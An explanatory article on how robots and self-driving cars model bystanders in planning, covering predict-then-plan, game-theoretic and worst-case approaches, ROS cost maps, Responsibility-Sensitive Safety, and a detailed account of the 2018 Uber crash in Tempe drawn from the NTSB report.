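# How robots, self-driving cars and learning agents model bystanders, as obstacles or as agents with goals

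## How a planning system represents the people around it

Whether a robot or self-driving car makes a good move among people depends on what those people do, so engineers give it some model of them. In the simplest models, a person is a shape that stays where the sensors last detected it, while in the most elaborate, a person has a destination, watches the machine, and changes course in response to it. Many of these people are bystanders, meaning that the machine's actions affect them but it does not serve them. A passenger in a robotaxi is a user, while a pedestrian at the kerb or a driver in the next lane is a bystander.

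### From sensors to a plan

A safety report by Waymo (2020), Alphabet's robotaxi company, reduced driving to four questions: "Where am I?", "What's around me?", "What will happen next?" and "What should I do?" Engineers have traditionally split this work among separate modules, and the review *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists three. Perception turns raw sensor data into a more abstract description, such as boxes around objects. Prediction estimates where each road user will soon be. Planning computes the vehicle's own path from the scene and everyone else's predicted paths. A controller then turns that path into steering and braking.

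The planning module, or planner, chooses the machine's next actions. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes it as taking in the predicted trajectories of surrounding agents, along with map and location data, and producing a sequence of timed waypoints for the car to follow. The planner therefore receives a pedestrian as a box with one or more predicted paths. Waymo, for example, describes its software as predicting many possible paths for each road user. The planner can take into account whether the pedestrian has seen the car, or what she would do if it slowed down, only if someone has designed a way to represent that information.

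Newer systems divide the work less clearly between modules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. Some of Waymo's competitors rely increasingly on one "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into motion, a trend that a Waymo vice president criticised in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The three jobs remain a useful way to think about such systems, because a network that produces no explicit forecast still brakes for some people and not for others, and this depends on some implicit prediction of what they will do.

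### Objectives, constraints and policies

To compare one path with another, a planner needs a score. The objective is the quantity it tries to maximise. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, give a typical one, which rates each candidate trajectory by

reward = distance + w_p × progress + w_c × comfort

The car's own score accounts for other people only in its distance term, which applies one penalty to a trajectory that collides with another road user's and another to one that comes too close. Progress runs from 0 to 1, comfort is either 0 or 1, and the weights w_p and w_c set how much each counts.

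A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet, such as keeping a minimum distance from a person. A penalty only lowers a plan's score, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If squeezing past someone loses three points and gains five points of progress, a planner with only a penalty squeezes past. A constraint would rule that plan out, so the planner would have to look for another path or wait. Real systems combine the two. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer on board the car, which checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws.

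A policy is a rule, often learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A planner searches among candidate paths on the spot, whereas a learned policy does most of its searching during training, by trying actions in simulation and collecting rewards or penalties. It may not explicitly forecast what pedestrians will do, in which case its assumptions about people come from the people in its training. If the simulator only replays recorded traffic, the other road users are, in Waymo's words, "completely indifferent to your actions", and a policy trained only there never meets a pedestrian who stops for it. nuPlan, a simulator that many driving researchers use as a benchmark, has a reactive mode in which other cars adjust to the vehicle under test, but its pedestrians still follow their recorded paths, as *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues,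 2025) points out.

### The usual formula

Let x stand for the current state of the scene, meaning where everyone is and how fast they are moving. Let u_R be a sequence of actions the machine could take over the next few seconds, and u_H what the person does over the same period (R for robot, H for human). R_R is the machine's objective, added up over those seconds. The usual planner then solves this problem:

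choose u_R to maximise E[ R_R(x, u_R, u_H) ], with u_H drawn from P(u_H | x)

The forecast, P(u_H | x), is the probability of each thing the person might do, given the scene. E averages a plan's utility over those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the machine picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

The prediction P(u_H | x) depends on x but not on the machine's own action, u_R. The planner may compare a hundred candidate paths, from stopping dead to driving straight through, but it uses the same prediction of the person's behavior for all of them. This approach is called predict-then-plan because the machine forecasts other people's paths first, then chooses its own as if its choice could not affect them. It does react to people, since it recomputes everything a moment later with fresh sensor data, but its plans never account for people reacting to it.

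*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting behaviour physically safe but "defensive and opaque". In the worst case, known as the freezing robot problem, a planner stops or hesitates because it judges every path through a crowd unsafe. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) argues that no improvement in forecasting accuracy can fix this, because the planner does not model the link between its own plan and other people's behaviour.

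Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same objection in the title of a talk, "Humans Should Not Be Obstacles". *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) explains the idea. When a car starts to merge in front of a driver, the driver brakes. A car whose software ignores this may never get onto the highway, or may sit at a four-way stop while others keep going. Dragan starts with a two-player game between a robot and a human. Each player's reward depends on what both do, and neither necessarily knows the other's reward.

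Dragan ends the talk by also warning against treating the person as a player who solves this game, since people are not perfect game solvers. The written account gives three reasons. Computing the solution is intractable. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, so even a planner that could compute them all would not know which one the person had in mind. And people do not make everyday decisions this way. The abstract of another Dragan talk, in the CMU Robotics Institute's *RI Seminar* series, calls human behaviour "sometimes strategic, often irrational, and nearly always influenceable", and the usual formula cannot represent the last of these properties.

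### Six models of a person

The models in use run roughly from the poorest to the richest, and each changes a particular part of the formula.

1. Static object. The forecast puts all its probability on the person staying at the spot where the sensors last detected them. This assumption played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.
2. Forecast path. The person moves, and P(u_H | x) describes where. The simplest version extends their current velocity in a straight line; others use a neural network. The formula stands exactly as written above.
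3. Person who makes room. The planner maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H) over u_R and u_H together. It picks the best joint plan and counts on the person to carry out their half.
4. Follower. The forecast becomes P(u_H | x, u_R), so the person's behaviour now depends on the machine's plan. In the sharpest version the person gives a best response, the action that maximises their own reward R_H given what the machine does. A leader-follower game has this structure: the machine commits to a move and the person best-responds.
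5. Co-player. Each side's action depends on what it expects of the other, so the planner cannot work out either one first. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.
6. Learner. The forecast becomes P(u_H | x, u_R, h), where h is the history of the person's encounters with such machines. A move that works today can change how people treat the machine tomorrow.

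Surveys classify these models in other ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, sort models of other drivers into obstacles, rational followers and mutually dependent actors. *Driving is a Game* uses the term "Human Leader" for predict-then-plan, because the system predicts the person's path first and then plans the car's path around it. This is the opposite of a leader-follower game in which the machine leads. Engineers can often swap one model of the person for another. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset of robots moving among people, used one robot planner with five settings: no perception of people, static obstacles, constant velocity, a learned forecast, and a cooperative planner that works out the robot's and the people's paths together.

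A richer model of people is not always better. Wang and colleagues defend the obstacle model up to a point, because people react slowly compared with how often a machine replans, so their course is nearly fixed during one planning step. The follower model requires an estimate of the other driver's reward, and researchers have used different rules to decide who leads and who follows in the same driving task. Distelzweig and colleagues warn in *Driving is a Game* that planners can become overconfident when they rely on everyone following a joint plan.

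Benchmark results are just as mixed. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig and colleagues gave planners that combine prediction with planning the true future paths of the road users around them, and the planners did no better. In one simulated scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when given the correct forecast, after avoiding a collision in the same scene with its own inaccurate one. This is evidence that those planners used forecasts badly, but it does not show that forecasts are useless. As of September 2026, according to *INTERACT*, the strongest earlier planners on the nuPlan benchmark that reasoned about other road users at all still assumed those users would move at constant velocity. *INTERACT* forecasts how others will react to each of a few candidate manoeuvres. It beat those planners, by the widest margin in scenes where success depends on other people's reactions.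 Such scenes are rare in the standard tests, which is one reason models that treat people as obstacles have performed so well there.

### Predicting goals and giving them weight

Models further down the list give the machine a fuller picture of what people want, but how well it takes care of them is a separate design choice. The system can use the person's reward R_H in its forecast, to help predict what the person will do, or in its objective, to help decide what the machine should do.

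Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a system that does the first without the second. They estimated a reward function for human drivers by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from observed behaviour to the goals that would explain it. The car used this function to predict how a driver would respond to each of its possible plans. It then chose the plan that scored highest on its own objective:

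choose u_R to maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H), where u_H is the action that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

In the work by Sadigh and colleagues, the car uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do. A poster on the work compares a car that models the driver as a moving obstacle, which merges behind, with one that models the driver's response, which merges ahead because it expects the driver to brake. Braking lowers the driver's reward, and the car's software could in principle compute by how much, but the loss affects the car's choice only by changing what the driver will do. In other simulated scenes, the car blocked two lanes to push a driver into a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. Dragan explains that the car's own reward was higher in the intersection case if the person went first, though backing up looks like courtesy. The gain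 reported in the user study was also a higher reward for the robot.

None of this makes the car reckless, since its objective can still penalise collisions. But a penalty for hitting things protects a lamp post in the same way. To count what the driver wants, the objective would need a further term, as in the general form that Wang and colleagues give:

reward = α_1 × (reward to self) + α_2 × (reward to others)

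In the merging example, α_2 is zero. Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley later proposed a cost that includes a courtesy term, to replace what CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017) calls a "purely selfish cost".

A system can also give people's safety absolute priority without modelling their goals. For example, a warehouse robot might halt whenever someone comes within two metres, without predicting where that person is going, so it may well stop in the doorway they are heading for.

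### The crossing example

A small example lets us compare the models on equal terms. A car and a pedestrian are approaching a point where their paths cross, and no traffic light settles who goes first. If neither slows down, they will reach the point at the same time. Each can go or yield. Whoever yields loses 4 seconds, even if both yield. A collision counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds for each.

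| | Walker goes | Walker yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | car 1,000, walker 1,000 | car 0, walker 4 |
| Car yields | car 4, walker 0 | car 4, walker 4 |

The numbers are invented for illustration, and they simplify a good deal. A real collision hurts the walker far more than the car, and real people can slow down a little instead of choosing between two actions. The table still captures the structure of the situation, in which the car and the walker want the same piece of road at the same moment, each would rather go first, and both would much rather lose 4 seconds than collide.

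The table includes the walker's costs whether or not the car's planner uses them. The planner can ignore them, use them to predict whether the walker will stop, or add them to the costs it tries to minimize.

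## People as static objects

Standard software for indoor robots still assumes by default that people will stay where they are. This works better than one might expect because the robot checks their positions again a fraction of a second later. Rechecking helps much less for a car traveling at 45 mph.

### Cost maps and safety margins

The Robot Operating System (ROS), a software toolkit for building robots, stores obstacles in an occupancy grid, a flat map of the floor whose cells are each free, occupied or unknown. The ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d* explains how sensor readings change the grid. When a laser beam hits something, the software marks that cell as occupied. It also clears the cells between the sensor and that point, since the beam could not have passed through an obstacle. As a person walks across a room, the software marks the cells they enter and clears the ones they leave, but no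 cell records a speed or a direction. The cells also don't record what kind of object is in them, so a table, a shoe and a person's leg at the same spot would all be marked the same way.

The software then turns the grid into a cost map, which gives each cell a number for how bad it would be to have the robot's centre there. Occupied cells get a "lethal" cost. A cell that is closer to an obstacle than the robot's own radius also means a certain collision. Farther out, the cost falls exponentially, up to a cut-off distance known as the inflation radius:

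cost = 253 × e^(−k × (d − r))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the robot's radius, and k sets how steeply the cost falls. The example settings in *Costmap 2D*, part of the documentation for the current ROS navigation software, Nav2, use a round robot with a radius of 22 cm. For that robot, a cell half a metre from a person has a cost of about 191 if k is 1, and about 62 if k is 5. According to the *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), a steep curve lets the robot pass close to obstacles, while a gentle one keeps it in the middle of the free space. The guide recommends a margin around walls wide enough to nearly fill the corridors, and a person in the corridor gets the same margin.

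Next, the robot searches the map for a path. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, describe a division of labour in which a global planner finds a route through the whole environment and a local planner follows it, taking account of how the robot can actually move. The global planners all extend Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding the cheapest path through a network. One of them prices each step from cell to cell as

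travel cost = step length × (1 + w × cell cost / maximum cost)

If the weight w is 2, crossing a cell at half the maximum cost adds as much to a path's total cost as crossing two free cells. The robot therefore makes a small detour around a person when that path has a lower total cost than squeezing past. Macenski and colleagues also note that one planner's long straight paths make the robot easier for bystanders to predict, which requires no model of the bystanders.

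### Why frequent replanning helps, and where it stops helping

Planning of this kind is fast enough for a robot to replace its plan many times a minute. Macenski and colleagues timed five planners on 1,000 random trips across a cluttered map of 10,000 square metres, and the averages ranged from 39 to 94 milliseconds. In Nav2's example settings, the map of the robot's immediate surroundings updates five times a second. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 cm between updates, which is less than the 55 cm inflation radius in the same settings. A slow robot that can stop almost on the spot can tolerate an error of that size.

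In *Learning to Move with Affordance Maps*, Qi, Mullapudi and colleagues (2020) use a planner that treats moving creatures like any other obstacle. They say it can avoid them as long as it replans often enough. They worked in VizDoom, a simulator based on a video game, and trained a network to recognise dangerous ground from places where the simulated agent had been harmed. This training helps compensate for the static assumption, because the network learns from images recorded shortly before the harm, and a monster may have moved in between. The danger zone it learns to draw can therefore include places the monster has yet to reach. The map holds no velocities, but its margins are wider around things that tend to move.

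The approach has limits on real robots. *EgoNav* (2026) tested an indoor navigation system with moving obstacles placed at random along its route, and found that purely reactive avoidance works when there is little movement. Fast obstacles on random paths were hard to evade, and swerving could take the robot so far off its route that it had to work out its position again. *Stochastic Occupancy Grid Map Prediction in Dynamic Scenes* (2022) took a standard local planner that uses only the current positions of obstacles and added their predicted positions to its cost map. The robot then took safer paths and had fewer collisions, especially with moving pedestrians.

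Treating people as static causes two problems that a faster computer cannot fix. A planner may choose to pass a walking person on the side they are walking towards, because that side is empty at the moment. It also does not count a person about to enter the machine's path as an obstacle until they are in it. A car at 44 mph needs about two seconds to stop even with full braking, and in that time a walker covers roughly 3 metres, most of the width of a lane. A pedestrian can therefore be outside the lane at the last moment when braking would still work, and in the middle of it when the car arrives. Updating more often does not prevent this, because the lane is clear in every update until the pedestrian enters it.

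Widening the safety margin around each person does not fix this. A car that kept 3 metres from everyone would brake for many people on the pavement. In a crowd, the margins would overlap and close every gap, which is one cause of the freezing robot problem.

### The crossing example with a static walker

If the walker in the crossing example is standing at the kerb when the car's planner chooses, a static model gives her no chance of stepping out. The planner then counts no penalty for going and a 4-second delay for yielding, so the car goes.

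If the true chance of her stepping out is 1 in 50, going carries an expected penalty of 1,000 / 50 = 20 seconds, compared with 4 for yielding. The two options are equal at a chance of 1 in 250. Above that, yielding is better, but a planner using the static model still goes because it assigns zero probability to her moving. Raising the collision penalty from 1,000 seconds to a million would not change the plan, because the penalty is multiplied by zero.

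Replanning helps because a car that detects a pedestrian stepping out can still stop if it does so early enough, losing only 4 seconds. If the chance of her stepping out is 1 in 50, going becomes the better choice when the car can stop in time in a little over four-fifths of the cases where she does. A delivery robot at walking pace might well stop that reliably. For a car at city speed, it depends on how far away the car is when she moves, and the static model gives it no reason to slow down beforehand.

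### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

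Uber's software was more elaborate than a cost map. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted possible paths from the object's tracking history (where the sensors had previously detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated their current position as static and counted them as possible obstacles only if that position was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross by extending their observed velocity, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as new.

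The car's log shows how these rules worked together.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and static |
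| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

For about four seconds the software switched between two wrong forecasts. In one, she stood still. In the other, she travelled along the left lane in the direction of traffic. Neither forecast crossed the car's path, so the planner did not slow down for her. (The small loss of speed in the log began because the route included a right turn ahead.)

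When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median, where the left-turn lanes begin. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane. Those two positions and the time between them were enough to show that she was walking across the road. The sensors had supplied both positions, but the system had changed its classification of her twice in between, and each time it discarded her earlier positions.

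At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as a static object partly inside the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. But she was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan would have taken the car into the space she was about to enter. This is the mistake to expect from a planner that assumes people stay put. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

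Uber had defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took control. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. The car instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

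### Rival causes

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. The estimate allows for the curve the car was leaving and includes tests of what a driver could see on the same road at night, so it is hard to dispute that an attentive operator would probably have saved the woman.

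The operator's failure does not make the software's mistake any less serious, because her job was to catch such mistakes. Her failure was also foreseeable. The investigators cite research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and its managers rarely looked at the cabin video, which would have shown them operators using their phones.

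The Volvo also had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking, which shut off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, varying the woman's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

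The manufacturer ran these simulations on its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. A physical test supports the results, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

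Volvo's brakes would have come on only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. So braking hard at that moment would probably have prevented the collision, or nearly prevented it. In most of the simulated runs, slowing down gave the woman time to walk clear. This makes Uber's braking limits a strong alternative to the bad forecast as an explanation for the crash.

The limit on how fast braking could build up may have mattered more than the one-second suppression. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s². Had it started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept within both limits, it would have slowed by only about 8 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking, it would have slowed by about 16 mph. The NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk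 of testing on public roads, and that switching off the Volvo system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

### How much the NTSB attributes to the missing goal

According to the analysis in the NTSB's final report on the crash, the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. Some accounts overstate the role of the crosswalk rule. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which identifies the victim as Elaine Herzberg, says that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. A less careful sentence in the earlier, factual part of the NTSB report suggests the same, attributing the failure to classify Herzberg to the lack of a crosswalk.

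In that analysis, the NTSB gives three reasons that together explain why the software could not predict her path: it never identified her as a pedestrian, it ignored her tracking history when her classification changed, and it could not assign her a goal of jaywalking. The NTSB does not rank the missing goal against the other two reasons.

The log supports a rough ranking of these flaws by the harm they did. The missing jaywalking goal probably did the least direct harm, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and so would not have given her a pedestrian's goal anyway. The rule that "other" objects have no goal did more, most clearly at 1.5 seconds, when it led to the plan to steer around her. The loss of her tracking history did more still. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds the software classified her as a vehicle and then a bicycle, classes that could have goals, but it still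 predicted that she would stay put because it had no earlier positions for her. For much of the remaining time it gave her the wrong goal, traveling along the left lane. Software that assigned no goals to anyone but kept track of where she had been would probably have forecast her path better.

The formal findings do not explicitly mention the goal. The relevant finding is that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations, including the software's inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path. The statement of probable cause names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and does not mention path prediction. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, its lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a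 crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber had trained the operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, but its software had no goal it could assign to a pedestrian crossing there. In a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

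### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even when this could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber now left Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

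At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that the sensors had gathered enough information to save her. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the missing jaywalking goal, because the new software also classified her correctly and kept her tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, adds that the September version contained other changes too. Uber did not report a run that changed only the jaywalking goal.

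## People as moving objects with a forecast path

Uber's revised software, which would have braked for Herzberg, predicted that she would cross the road. A forecast lets a planner leave room where a person is heading, which a static model cannot do. It also introduces new ways to fail, since it may be so vague that every path looks dangerous, or so confident that the planner relies on a single guess.

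### From a track to a plan

In predict-then-plan systems, tracking software estimates each person's position and velocity from recent sensor readings. A forecasting model then extends those tracks a few seconds into the future, and the planner scores its candidate paths against these forecasts. The planner constantly replans, which engineers call receding horizon control.

The simplest forecast assumes that people keep their current velocity. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the usual way to compute it, a Kalman filter, which keeps a best estimate of a person's position and velocity along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For each step into the future, the uncertainty changes by

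Σ_next = A Σ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

Σ is a matrix holding the uncertainty about a person's position and velocity. A is the constant-velocity rule, which turns uncertainty about someone's speed into uncertainty about where they will be. The last term adds the effect of random accelerations, whose size is W. Each new sensor reading shrinks Σ again, but there are no readings of future positions, so the uncertainty grows with every step of the forecast.

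The uncertainty in a forecast path grows quickly. Suppose the software knows a walker's position to within 10 cm and her velocity to within 0.3 metres per second (both standard deviations). Even if she never speeds up or turns, the standard deviation of her forecast position is 32 cm after one second and 1.5 metres after five. At five seconds, a band wide enough to contain her 95 percent of the time is about 6 metres across, which is wider than most corridors.

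Learned forecasts can reduce uncertainty about where a person will walk. Trautman used Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole paths instead of predicting one moment at a time, and fitted them to recorded tracks of people in a university cafeteria. The model combined straight-line walking, gentle curves and sensor noise. When a person's destination was known, the model treated it as one more measurement, which reduced the uncertainty along the entire path. When it was unknown, the model mixed the paths to several food stations, weighted by how often people went from one station to another.

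A planner with this model predicts people's goals in some detail, but if it uses each person's forecast separately, it still plans as if nobody will react to the robot.

### How much risk to accept

When the planner chooses an action based on uncertain forecasts, it can treat the risk of collision as a penalty or as a constraint. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the constraint as a requirement that the vehicle stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses the tolerance ε.

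In the crossing example the two methods can come to the same thing. Going is worthwhile only if the chance of conflict is below the 1 in 250 worked out earlier, or 0.4 percent. Now suppose there are several walkers near the crossing, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being in the way. The chance that at least one of them is in the way is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n walkers. For four it is 0.3994 percent, and the car goes. For five it is 0.499 percent, and the car stops.

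No single walker poses enough risk to make the car wait, and the fifth is no more likely to step out than the others. If the car waits 4 seconds and five new walkers have arrived by then, the planner will choose to wait again. On a busy street this can repeat indefinitely, because the planner never adds up future delays.

A better forecast changes the limit on how many walkers the car will pass. If the software could establish that each walker had only a 0.01 percent chance of being in the way, the car would go past 40 of them but stop for 41. The limit also depends on treating walkers as independent. Five friends walking together may all step out or all stay put, so their combined risk is closer to that of one walker than of five.

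### Planning for the worst case

A planner can also use worst-case planning, which doesn't need probabilities. It works out everywhere a person could reach at an assumed top speed and keeps the machine out of that whole area. Someone who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle 12 metres across after two seconds, so one person standing on the pavement would keep the machine off an ordinary street.

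Worst-case methods are appealing because they can come with a proof that the machine will not hit anyone, as long as nobody exceeds the assumed top speed and the sensors work. But Zheng and colleagues note that these methods can themselves cause the freezing robot problem, and that computing them exactly becomes intractable once the description of the scene has about five dimensions.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain why a car cannot be safe against everything. On a busy highway it often has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and if one of them swerves into it, it cannot avoid a crash. The only way to never be in that position is to stay in the parking lot. Working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which plans for the worst that other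 people might *reasonably* do.

The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns this into five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not force your way through when others fail to yield, even if you have priority.
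4. Take extra care wherever something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if it happens to be accelerating at a, the most the model allows. The third is its stopping distance after that, braking at b_min. The last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as the model assumes it ever will, at b_max. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

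For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 22 metres. If the rear car must allow for the front car stopping instantly, b_max is infinite, the last term is zero and the gap becomes 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, which would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters, because each is an assumption that a driver is entitled to make about other people.

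When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over. A car following this rule provably never hits the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. A car can check the rule against each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, which takes little computation. If everyone obeyed all the rules, there would be no accidents. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, however, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide.

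Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a reading of the duty of care in which a careful car should never affect anyone else. Such a car would change lanes only into a gap so large that the drivers behind didn't have to adjust, and it would block traffic. A predict-then-plan car behaves almost this way.

Reasonable assumptions about pedestrians depend on the type of road, according to a presentation on RSS hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. On a street without sidewalks, the car should expect people to walk and play in the road. Sidewalks draw people away from the road, so cars can go faster. If a pedestrian does something the assumptions exclude, the fifth rule still protects her, but the proof no longer covers her.

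*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS model as widely adopted but its safe distances as intentionally conservative, which suits a safety guarantee but doesn't help testers find out what a car could physically survive. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS can assign responsibility when a vehicle's departure from the prescribed response benefits other road users.

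### The freezing argument

Much of the research before 2010 assumed that robots freeze in crowds because their forecasts are too uncertain, and that better forecasts would get them moving. Some groups built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others capped the forecast's uncertainty by hand, because they expected the robot to replan soon with new sensor readings.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied the problem in crowds whose movements the robot could not predict with certainty. Trautman's thesis gives a full argument that this diagnosis is wrong.

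1. The planner picks the path with the lowest expected cost, meaning the path's length plus penalties for collisions.
2. Its forecast of other people does not depend on which path it picks.
3. Suppose the forecast is perfect. Each person's future is then a known line through space and time, and the robot has to find a way between the lines.
4. The room has a fixed area. Every extra person uses up some of the free space, so as people fill the room, the cost of even the best path rises without bound.
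5. Real forecasts are uncertain, and uncertainty spreads each person over more of the room. This can only raise the cost further.

So if a robot with perfect forecasts freezes in a dense enough crowd, a robot with imperfect forecasts will freeze too. On this view, the solution is to drop premise 2 and model how people and robots make room for each other. Trautman later tested this approach in 488 runs through a busy cafeteria.

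The fourth premise is an idealisation, since a room can hold only so many people. The argument therefore establishes only that the robot gets stuck above some density, and Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts help below it. The argument gives no value for that density, which will depend on the width of the robot, the shape of the room and how people happen to be walking. For example, two people walking side by side can block a corridor that would still have room for the robot if twenty people were walking in single file.

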